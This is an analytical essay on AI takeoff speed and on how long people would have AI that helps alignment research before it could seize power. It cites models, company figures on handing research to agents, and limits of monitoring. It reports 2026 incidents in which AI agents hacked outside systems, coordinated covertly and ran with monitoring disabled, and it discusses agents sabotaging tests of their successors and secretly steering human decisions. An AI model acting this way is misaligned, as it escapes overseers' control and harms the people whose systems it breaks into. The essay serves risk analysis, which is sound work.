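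In one hypothetical timeline, AI first speeds up alignment research in month 0, can do all of a developer's research by month 30, and becomes superintelligent in month 42. Takeoff, from full automation to superintelligence, lasts 12 months regardless of when AI becomes able to take power. If that happens in month 36, the window lasts 36 months, and the developer has fully automated researchers for the last six. If it happens in month 24, the window lasts 24 months and closes before full automation.

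So an estimate of takeoff has little bearing on how long people will have AI that helps them somewhat. It matters for the period between full automation and D, when supporters of the bet hope to get the enormous gains.

### How the feedback loop works

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has built several models of takeoff. One from 2023 covered investment, better chips and the partial automation of research. In 2025 he and Daniel Eth considered the narrower question of whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress through better software, without more chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then tried to estimate how fast that progress would be.

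Software here means everything that improves AI apart from computing power, such as algorithms and training data. Software has doubled when the improvement is worth as much to the developer as running twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips.

The answer then depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Let r be the number of times software doubles when researchers double their cumulative effort. The simplest version of the model has three steps.

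1. Each doubling of software requires the total effort so far to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
2. AI does all the research, so when software doubles, the research workforce doubles too.
3. The time needed is the effort divided by the workforce. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

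If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, improvements get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
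|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 months | 13 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 17 months | 40 months | 214 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as good, and they take from a year and a half to nearly 18 years, depending on r. This is why people who study takeoff argue so much about r. But D could come long before the tenth doubling. If AI can take power after three doublings, D comes 10 to 17 months after full automation across the same range of r. The length of the window then depends more on how much further AI must improve to become dangerous, and on how long the first doubling takes, than on whether progress later accelerates.

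The simple version also exaggerates how much r matters, because it assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers duplicate one another's work and have to share chips. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply the exponent by p, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the workforce doubles. Their median guess for p is 0.3, so doubling the workforce makes progress only about 23% faster. If the first doubling still takes four months, ten doublings now take 30 months at r = 1.5, 40 at r = 1 and 62 at r = 0.7. The slowest case takes about twice as long as the fastest, down from more than twelve times as long in the simple version.

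### How large is r?

The best data on r come from computer vision. Epoch AI found that each time the number of researchers doubled, the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times. Davidson and Houlden start from this figure and correct it for the ways in which automated research on language models would differ:

- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also lets a developer build a more capable model with the same chips.
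- They raise it to 4 to allow for improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and fine-tuning.
- They cut it to 3, because their scenario has no growth in chips for experiments.
- They cut it to 1.7, because researchers would no longer be the first to try out ideas at each new scale of hardware.
- They cut it to 1.2, because most fields yield less as they mature.

Every value in this sequence is above 1, but most of the corrections are educated guesses. Another reduction as large as the last would bring r down to 0.7, the value in the slowest case in the table. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

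A more recent estimate supports this. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that Ho and Whitfill found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and the model is simplified.

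r can't stay above 1 forever, since software can't improve without limit. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first fully automated researchers would leave room for another 6 to 16 powers of ten of improvement in efficiency. They got there by comparing AI with the human brain, which learns from far less computation, and then asking how much better than a brain a learning system could be. In their model r falls steadily towards zero as software approaches the limit. With their median values, progress speeds up at first and starts to slow again after a few powers of ten.

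### How fast would it start?

Davidson and Houlden's median for the first doubling is much shorter than four months. They think software has recently been doubling about every three months, and they expect full automation to speed this up.

To estimate how much faster progress would be, Davidson and Houlden imagine a company replacing each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much labour. A simple economic model with their median assumptions gives progress about 15 times as fast. Five AI researchers, asked directly, estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. When they estimated each source of the gain separately, their answers were nearly three times as high on average, so these numbers depend a good deal on how one asks. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 times for software progress,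 with a median of 8.

At 8 times the old pace, the first doubling takes about 11 days, compared with six weeks at 2 times and about three days at 32 times. Doubling this starting speed halves the length of the whole takeoff, whereas changing r does not have a proportional effect.

They then ran the model many times, drawing each parameter's value from its range. They found roughly a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in a single year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. With every parameter at its median, the formula gives about ten months for those three years of progress.

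The model behind these figures leaves out any pauses to understand new systems, make them safe or assess legal risk. But it also assumes that the company gets no more chips after full automation, which probably makes the estimated takeoff too slow. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### Waiting for chips

Better software lets a developer run more AI workers, but it doesn't provide more chips for testing the workers' ideas. Many sceptics expect this limit to stop the feedback loop.

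The disagreement is about how well labour can substitute for computing power. In Davidson and Houlden's model it partly can, because workers with few chips can choose their experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and lose fewer to bugs. As a result, 900 times the labour yields 15 times the progress in the model. But if every advance needed labour and computing power in a fixed ratio, 900 times the labour would yield almost no extra progress without more computing power.

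Chan and colleagues think the answer depends on whether companies need proportionally larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models, which nobody can yet settle from public data. If they do, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and automated researchers might find better ways to do this. AI companies could help settle the question by publishing how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

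*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superintelligence arrives quickly, reports that AI researchers who were asked about working with a tenth of their computing power expected to make progress about 40% more slowly. This suggests that chips matter less than sceptics think, although losing chips is different from sharing the same chips among 900 times as many workers.

A shortage of chips would help the bet if it slowed capabilities research more than alignment research, because people would have more time with highly capable AI researchers before D. But they could not count on the shortage lasting. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe two further feedback loops: progress in one field of technology can speed up research in others, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Both are slower than the software loop because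 they require building factories.

### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI is already speeding up its own progress enough for that progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

In the model, better algorithms affect research in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, usually making it harder, and they produce more capable AI, which helps to find it. For each effect, the model uses the percentage change in the rate of improvement from a 1% improvement in the algorithms. If the two changes add up to more than 1%, progress accelerates by itself.

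Cunningham and colleagues restate this condition in terms that are easier to measure. The loop sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% a point since the launch of coding agents, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The index has lately risen by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a 9% gain per point compounds to make research 3.3 times as productive each year, compared with 7.1 times for a 15% gain. Research could therefore be getting much more productive every year without the loop sustaining itself.

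On these numbers it has not taken off yet, but the 9% seems to be rising. The 9% is based on engineers' own reports, which tend to be too generous, so the true figure may be lower. In a separate note for METR (2026), two of the nine co-authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The window can be short even if the loop never sustains itself. The definition of a self-sustaining loop holds people and chips fixed, but companies are adding both. METR found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they used to, which is consistent with a loop that does not yet sustain itself.

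Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI could become much better at the narrow work of optimising algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. This would affect the window more than takeoff. Scores on AI companies' own tests would rise sharply, while the broad skills needed to outmanoeuvre governments improved at their usual pace. D could be years away even though AI research had been automated, so people could have a long window. But the same narrow systems might also be mediocre at the parts of alignment research that nobody can score.

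### The time it takes to go round

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks economic models of this kind make the most extreme outcomes seem too easy to reach. In some of these models, progress becomes infinitely fast within a finite time. Nobody expects that to actually happen, but it indicates how sharply progress would accelerate before something stopped it. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that progress can become infinitely fast in a finite time only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

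If a company has to train a new model in each round, and training takes three months, ten rounds take 30 months no matter how large the improvements are. But if the first round takes three months and each later round takes 30% less time than the one before, even infinitely many rounds would take only ten months in total. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses a graph to illustrate that even a fixed gain per round can produce infinite growth when the rounds shorten quickly enough.

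Training runs are the most obvious obstacle to such rapid progress. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can currently take three months or more, but they found no direct evidence of how much this would slow progress. Companies can repeatedly improve an existing AI model without starting again, and more efficient training could shorten each run. In a version of Davidson and Houlden's model where the company had to spend some of its software gains on shortening its training runs, the chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed.

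Ord's result is a good reason to doubt the most explosive curves, and he also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. His result is less helpful for judging how long the window would last, because D requires only a finite amount of progress. If one three-month round were enough to turn a useful system into a dangerous one, D would not require the rounds to get any shorter.

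### The estimates side by side

Older guesses varied widely. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 of an intelligence explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds", and in 2014 Bostrom considered days or weeks plausible. In Davidson and Houlden's model, an explosion as short as days looks very unlikely without a new kind of AI. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would go beyond a tenfold increase, which is a little over three doublings.

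Several recent estimates count from the present instead of from full automation. In June 2026, Irving told Reed he expected superintelligence in two or three years. He said it might take 10 to 20 years, and hoped it would. He was mainly unsure whether AI would stay much worse at tasks that call for judgement than at tasks whose answers are easy to check.

In 2022, Christiano argued against Yudkowsky that AI would be useful before it was catastrophically dangerous. He now expects the dangerous stage to arrive soon. In his Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto in November 2026, he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months. In the second lecture, he extended the shorter range to 18 months (BetaKit, 2026). He thought the chance of a takeover would be about even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as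 they could. He called every such number a subjective opinion, because there is no set of similar events from which to calculate one.

He expects acceleration mainly because of what happened in mathematics. He argued that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He accepts that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, but it is also receiving far more money and attention because the companies want to automate it. The comparison shows that a field can change suddenly once AI becomes good enough at it. It is a weaker guide to speed, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, whereas testing a new way of training AI may take weeks on thousands of chips.

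| Source | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (2025) | From an AI that codes better than any human to superintelligence at all cognitive work | 13 months |
| Davidson and Houlden (August 2025) | How much progress fits into one year after full automation | More than 3 years' worth: about 60%. More than 10 years' worth: about 20% |
| Irving, interviewed by Reed (June 2026) | From the interview to superintelligence | 2 to 3 years, possibly 10 to 20 |
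| Ord (August 2026) | Whether growth could become infinite in finite time | Harder than recent models suggest; gives no length |
| Chan and colleagues (September 2026) | From full automation to progress ten times as fast | About 1.5 years, if r stays at 1.2 to 1.9 and there are no other bottlenecks |
| Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) | Whether the loop already sustains itself | Not yet, but it is getting stronger |
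| Christiano (November 2026) | From the lecture to an AI takeover | High risk within 3 years, some risk within 6 to 12 months |

None of these is an estimate of the window, and averaging them would be meaningless. Christiano's comes closest, because a takeover can't happen before D. If U came at the end of 2025, a takeover between mid-2027 and late 2029 would mean a window of at most one and a half to four years, about one of which has already passed. This range is based on a reading of when he thinks the risk becomes serious, and he may well expect the window to last longer.

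The estimates are also less independent than they look in a table. Davidson and Eth co-wrote Chan's paper. Whitfill, who helped produce the values of r that Chan's paper relies on, co-wrote Cunningham's. If the basic model leaves out something important, several of these estimates are wrong for the same reason.

Experts outside this small group do not even agree on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on this question and warned that new data may not settle it, because people with different assumptions about how research works will interpret the same data differently. Genewein and colleagues leave open both explosive change over months and slow change over decades. They expect growth would eventually bend into an S-shape as obstacles accumulated, but do not know when.

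The evidence best supports a gap of months, or perhaps a couple of years, between full automation and AI far beyond human ability, if nobody slows progress down. A much longer gap is quite possible if chips turn out to be a hard limit. The estimates are much less helpful for judging where D falls within the gap.

### What the months are worth

The amount of alignment research done during the window depends on how long it lasts, how many AI researchers are working, how fast they work, and how much of their output people can use.

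A company that ran 1,000 automated alignment researchers for six months, each working at ten times human speed, would get 1,000 × 10 × 0.5 = 5,000 researcher-years of work. A team of 100 people would need 50 years to do the same amount.

Now suppose the company has 100 people who can each check 20 researcher-years of this work per year. In six months they check 100 × 20 × 0.5 = 1,000 researcher-years. The company either leaves the other 4,000 unread or acts on them without knowing whether they are right. Doubling the number of AI researchers would only add to the unchecked work. Doubling the length of the window would let people check twice as much, but the AIs would also produce twice as much, so four-fifths of it would still go unchecked.

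Even 5,000 researcher-years may overstate the work's value, because a thousand researchers working at once accomplish less than one researcher working a thousand times as long. Davidson and Houlden guess that in software research, ten times as many parallel workers produce only about four times as much useful effort. They know of no good evidence for this figure, and alignment may be different. If it applied here, the 1,000 researchers would accomplish as much as about 63 who lost nothing by working in parallel, and their six months would equal roughly 315 researcher-years.

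Some work also has to happen in order. A researcher who needs the result of one experiment before designing the next can't save time by hiring a colleague. An AI that thinks at ten times human speed can do at most five years' worth of consecutive human thinking in six months, however many copies the company runs, and less if it has to wait weeks for experiments.

Another difficulty with a rapid takeoff is that most of the work would come at the end. If the workforce doubled every month for six months, the AIs would do just over half of all their work in the last month. People would have five months to check the earlier work but only a few weeks to check the rest, which would come from newer systems they understood less well. A discovery in the final week would be of little use if it took a month to test and build into the next model.

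Extra reviewers may help a company in this position more than extra time. With 500 reviewers instead of 100, it could get through all 5,000 researcher-years within the original six months. But it would have to find and train the other 400 before the six months began.

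## What would end the window?

People can bring forward D, the date when AI could take power irreversibly, just by giving AI more access. For example, a company whose AI produces more research than its staff can check could let AI do the checking too, which would clear the backlog but put more of the company's work under AI control. AI can also bring D forward by breaking into systems it wasn't given access to. A developer that prevents both may still run out of time, because someone less careful may build, steal or download an equally capable model.

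### Handing over the work

In the companies that build AI, people are already passing much of their work to AI agents. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, divide this handover into three parts:

- execution, such as writing research code, preparing training data and scoring a model's answers during training;
- review, which means watching other agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their work;
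- decisions, both about which questions to investigate and about whether to go ahead with something costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or a release.

The handover is complete when agents develop their own successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises the work. Pistillo and colleagues think companies are close to handing over execution completely, are quickly handing over review, and have handed over decisions least.

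As AI takes over more of the steps in a project, the pressure to automate the remaining human steps grows. Suppose a round of research has ten steps, each of which takes a person a day and an AI almost no time. Automating the first step cuts the round from ten days to nine. Automating the ninth cuts it from two days to one, which doubles the company's speed. So a company gains the most speed by automating the last few steps, which people may have kept because they matter most.

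Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A session that never had to wait would finish in a fifth of the time, though a company would gain less overall because people can run several sessions at once. Competition adds to the pressure to reduce this waiting. Anthropic expects that once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself", so a company that keeps people in every step may fear falling behind permanently.

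### What the figures count

Companies have published several striking figures about the handover, and they are easy to misread.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over 90% | Code added to Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote, as of November 2026 |
| Over 90% | Anthropic's AI research in which AI does at least large parts of the task under close human direction, August 2026 |
| 26% | Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads", August 2026 |
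| About 30,000 | Agents at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, August 2026 |
| 5.7 | Eight-hour days of agent running time per OpenAI researcher per day, October 2026 |
| One in a million at most | Records of agent activity at Anthropic that human safety reviewers read |

The two figures above 90% measure different things, code and research. Pistillo and colleagues take the code figure from Anthropic's November announcement of new models. The research figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains what that figure covers. The code figure was already 80% by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so it has little room left to rise and will soon be no use for tracking the handover.

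The 26% is more informative. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Less than 1% of the work was at that level in February. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude worked with full autonomy. However, the company derived these figures from its own internal records, such as Slack messages, and an average doesn't show how the work is spread across projects. Claude could lead 26% of the tasks in every project, which would mean people are still involved everywhere, or all the tasks in about a quarter of the projects, which would mean some research already runs almost without them.

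OpenAI's figure of 5.7 measures how long agents run, and an agent can run for eight hours without producing anything useful. Sources also disagree about the unit. Infobae gives it as agent workdays per researcher per calendar day, while Pistillo and colleagues at one point give it as agent workdays per workday of human labour. If Infobae is right and researchers work five days in seven, agents run for about eight workdays for each day a person works. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that OpenAI's September figure of 3.1 was per human workday, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

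Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records a week, or one or two in every thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues infer a total of 50 to 100 million records a week. People read about 50 records a week. From an OpenAI report in March, they infer that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of OpenAI's coding agents went to a person for review.

These shares cover only dedicated safety review, not the reading an engineer does before using an agent's code. OpenAI's staff first noticed Astra underperforming on safety research during ordinary work of this kind. Anthropic also checks every action automatically before an agent takes it. In August its monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. So AI monitors may block many actions even when human reviewers read almost nothing. But the company then depends heavily on its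 monitors, which may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch.

Human reviewers are supposed to catch what the monitors miss, but they could easily be overwhelmed. At 50 records a week, Anthropic's reviewers would need almost two years to review an incident that produced 5,000 flags. They would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows how much faster or how well, because no company has published a test of its human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. US airport security does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto its staff's X-ray screens.

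### Who still decides

The main reason to think the handover has not closed the window is that people still make the most important decisions. Pistillo and colleagues found that senior staff and safety committees approve large training runs and releases. In November, OpenAI wrote that humans "remain a core part of the AI research loop". Even an agent that writes nearly all of a company's code can't release a new model if the company reserves that decision for a person and enforces the rule.

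Agents are beginning to take over smaller decisions, though. In an Anthropic project that The Next Web describes, people chose an AI safety problem, and nine agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing, the agents had closed 97% of the performance gap on the task, compared with the 23% that two human researchers closed in a week.

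A person can also approve a decision without really making it. If agents prepare the options, write the summary and recommend a choice, a busy manager will often agree. In one trial by Anthropic researchers, agents had secret instructions to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The agents' influence depends on how often people would have chosen it anyway. A company that wants human approval to be a real check has to test whether it is, for example by occasionally submitting a bad proposal to see whether anyone rejects it.

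It is also unclear which decisions companies will always keep for people. Anthropic has told investors it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" as AI does more of its research, but it has not said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues report that companies expect to complete the handover in 2027 or 2028. That probably overstates the companies' commitments, because an AI able to run the whole process could still lack permission to do so. OpenAI said in November that nobody should read its reporting as an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that outcome "not inevitable".

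Even if one company handed over all its work to AI, AI would not have power over humanity, because the government could still close the company and someone else would still own the power stations. But AI would then be training and testing its own successors. Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent passes on its aims to a more capable model and sabotages the tests that might reveal them. The window would end when one of these successors became able to take power, and by then people might no longer be able to discover its aims.

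### What an AI researcher has to be able to touch

The bet involves a dilemma because an AI needs some of the most sensitive access a company can give in order to do AI research. Pistillo and colleagues contrast an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with an automated researcher that designs new models and works on their alignment. The first can affect how efficiently models run, while the researcher can affect how the company trains and tests its next model.

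Alignment research may need the more dangerous kind of access, because it involves work on the training data, tests and monitors that are supposed to prevent or catch misalignment. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is the kind of work the bet calls for. A misaligned model could have used the same access to pass on its own aims. A developer that withholds this access loses much of the research that makes the window valuable, but granting it brings D closer and so shortens the window.

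Access is a matter of degree, so compromises are possible. An agent could choose its own questions but have only enough computing power for small experiments, and people could decide which results deserved a larger one. Pistillo and colleagues consider computing power especially important to track because it limits how much an agent can do with its freedom. They cite an estimate that an AI company would probably make less progress than it does now if it employed all the world's most brilliant people but had a hundredth of its current computing power. Tight limits would therefore slow research a great deal. But if Carlsmith is right that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capabilities experiments, the limits would slow alignment research less.

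Most of the work that currently benefits from this access isn't alignment research. In a sample week in July, safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research computing and about 12% of the computing for AI-driven research. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic classed work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. Even so, if a developer gave its agents sensitive access only for safety research, it could probably withdraw a lot of access without losing much of what the bet needs. It would give up most of the commercial benefit, which is presumably why no leading company is known to do this.

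### Losing power without a takeover

People could also give power away across society as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument, noting that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after them, and people have fewer ways to pressure institutions, since a strike achieves nothing if the employer doesn't need the strikers. These changes can reinforce one another. For example, companies that make money from AI could spend it lobbying for laws that let AI do still more.

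The window could end because people hand over a little power at a time, usually for a sensible reason, until they can no longer get it back. There might be no clear date D, and no AI would have to scheme or break a rule. Alignment research as defined here would not prevent this, because every system might be doing exactly what its developer intended.

One objection is that if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners still have the power. A few people might then rule everyone else, which would be terrible but would not be disempowerment by AI. The likely reply is that competition would push the owners to defer to AI too, because those who kept overruling it would fall behind, just as AI companies fear falling behind their rivals. This could happen, but it requires changes in employment, law and politics that would probably take many years. If the window lasts only a few years, something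 else is more likely to end it.

### AI that takes access

The clearest case of AI taking access nobody had given it is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI determined on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They also took over the group of computers running their test.

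Other intrusions occurred that year. Pistillo and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI's systems had interfered with US government websites, that one of its agents had infiltrated an Australian government site, and that others had secretly used a German wiki as a message board. Anthropic disclosed three of its four incidents in July. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and Meta has said that its AI hacked another. Pistillo and colleagues trace all of these incidents to the companies' internal use of AI, and class them as serious but containable.

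METR had warned of something like this in May. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. The companies gave METR access to their best internal models and had no right to approve the report. But they could remove their own non-public information from it, and any of them could have left the project without METR disclosing it. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies.

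In these events, limits on access failed at several companies within a few months. A developer estimating D therefore has to include access its models could gain through flaws it doesn't know about. Monitoring has gaps too. OpenAI's agents have started tasks with monitoring turned off, and METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report mentions "simple ways to disable monitoring" at Anthropic.

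Detection may be improving faster than response. OpenAI took about a week after the Hugging Face attack to work out that its agents were responsible. In September, when an agent in training found a way to reach an outside chatbot, OpenAI's monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. But stopping the training run took another two and a half hours. AI agents can do a lot in that time, even though it would be a quick response in most workplaces. Pistillo and colleagues describe such a delay as a temporary and unintentional handover.

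### From breaking in to holding on

None of the 2026 incidents shows that AI could hold power, which takes much more than hacking. As far as anyone has reported, the agents did not secure their own supply of chips, money or electricity, or resist for long once people knew what was happening. METR's finding that agents could start a rogue deployment but not sustain it supports this distinction.

However, this reassurance is temporary. METR was describing the models of February and March, before the July attack, and expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months. The known incidents are also mostly ones in which the AI was caught, and an AI that kept a small foothold somewhere without anyone noticing would not be among them.

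Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. According to podcast host Rob Wiblin's summary of the lectures, the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. This fits METR's finding that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's scoring worked.

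If Christiano is right, this is only limited reassurance, because both missing elements concern what the agents were trying to do, and a change in training could supply them without making a model more skilled. D depends on what an AI could do if it tried, so the agents' modest aims in July are not evidence that D is far away. But the agents might have failed even with greater ambition, because the attack did not test whether they could hold out against people trying to stop them.

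Christiano expects AI to have advantages over humanity in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. He also argues that shutting down a rogue AI would be harder than it sounds. The 2026 incidents are strong evidence of AI's hacking ability and show some ability to coordinate in large groups, but they provide little evidence about the rest of his list. They are therefore worrying mainly as evidence of how AI might begin to take power, and are much weaker evidence of how it would finish. Researchers could learn more by testing whether agents in a realistic simulation can keep control of systems after human defenders discover them.

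### Others do not wait

A careful developer can control only its own models, so the window can close for everyone if a rival reaches the same level of capability and gives its AI more access. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reportedly broke into outside systems, which suggests that no company has much of a lead in hacking.

The same capability can also reach people outside the leading companies through open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' weights (the numbers learned in training), run the models on their own computers, and change them, for example by training away their refusals. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson that open models lag the best closed models by four months.

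In the invented case above, the same systems could take power in month 9 with broad access but not until month 24 in isolation. Suppose a careful developer isolates them, but an open model four months behind reaches the level of skill they had in month 9. If someone with enough chips gives that model broad access, the window may close in month 13. The developer's caution would then have lengthened the window by only four months, although its own models would have stayed safely confined for another 11.

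The real delay could be longer than Epoch's four-month figure, which compares open models with the closed models that companies have released. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first. If a company's best internal model is three months ahead of anything it has released, an open model is about seven months behind it. A four-month delay also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If the pace doubles, four months brings as much improvement as eight months did before.

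Downloading a model doesn't provide the chips to run it at scale. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents working together, and most people could not afford to run that many copies of a large model for long, though governments and large companies could. So a dangerous open model would give many more groups a chance to end the window, even if it might not end on the day of the model's release.

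Theft would remove the delay entirely. A thief who copied the weights of a company's best internal model would immediately have an equally capable AI, without the company's isolation and monitoring. An AI that copied itself to outside computers would have much the same effect. Making models harder to steal, as Anthropic plans to do, would help protect against both.

A lead of several months still has some value. The careful developer could use its AI to find and fix flaws in widely used software before an open model learned to exploit them, and could warn governments about what the next open models could do. A less careful rival's AI might also never try to take power, even if it could. But competitors would set the schedule for the careful developer's work, which would also depend on other people installing the fixes and taking the warnings seriously. The developer would have only one chance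 to prepare for each open release, because a model that thousands of people have downloaded can't be switched off like one that runs only on a company's own computers.

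## Can the window be kept open for longer?

People can postpone D by slowing the growth of capability, so that AI able to take power arrives later, or by withholding power from existing systems by limiting what they can reach. In the invented example of two developers with the same AI, D came in month 9 for the developer that gave its AI broad access and in month 24 for the one that isolated it. If progress ran at half speed from month 0, those dates would become months 18 and 48.

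Halving the pace of AI development would also give people twice as long to study and use each model before a stronger one replaced it. Withholding access doesn't provide that extra time, though the developer gives up less because it can keep training new models. The restrictions then have to hold against AI that keeps getting better at breaking out, and after the break-ins of July 2026, nobody can assume that they will.

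People in the industry call deliberately slowing capability "pacing", but they define it differently. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, defines it as controlling when developers in a country or group of countries build AI above a given level of capability, which could include a complete halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses the word for a milder approach. Training continues, but companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

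### What a small lead could buy

A coalition of cautious developers might not have to slow anyone else down. According to a 2023 argument, it could do a great deal of alignment research with only a small lead if it stopped at the right moment.

1. The coalition improves its AI as fast as its rivals will when they reach the same stage, and lets none of its methods leak. The time its rivals need to catch up therefore stays the same.
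2. When the next improvement would carry a serious risk of takeover, the coalition stops all dangerous capabilities work.
3. Until its rivals catch up, it uses its chips and staff for alignment research.

The chips that trained the coalition's best model can then run copies of it. Suppose they can run 20,000 automated researchers, each working at 15 times human speed. Every month of the lead then provides 20,000 × 15 = 300,000 researcher-months of work, or 25,000 researcher-years. Even if 99% of this work was duplicated, wrong or impossible to check, a three-month lead would yield 750 useful researcher-years, which would take a hundred people more than seven years. The coalition could also use methods that are too slow for a company in a race, such as having people check far more of the output. And it could have some of the automated researchers work on demonstrating the danger to other companies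 and governments, which might then stop too.

However, the coalition could easily lose its lead. A thief who copied the model would erase the lead at once. A rival that doubled its pace by automating its own research would make up a six-month lead in three months. The coalition would also have to pay for its training runs, which is hard to do without selling access to the model, and that access gives rivals clues about how the model works. The most serious problem is that the coalition would have to use tests to identify the last safe model, and models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested.

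In 2026 no company had an obvious lead, and even open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. This doesn't refute the argument, which needs only a small lead, but a lead of a few weeks would leave a company almost no room to misjudge when to stop.

### Stopping early or stopping late

A pause produces more alignment research if it comes when AI is more useful. The table shows what a six-month pause would yield at different stages.

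| How much AI speeds up alignment research | Ordinary alignment research done in six months |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 months' worth |
| 3 times | 18 months' worth |
| 10 times | 60 months' worth |

If only the amount of work mattered, waiting for the tenfold speed-up would be better if the later pause had more than a 15% chance of happening, since 15% of 60 is 9. A developer that pauses alone has a further reason to wait, because it can use its lead only once.

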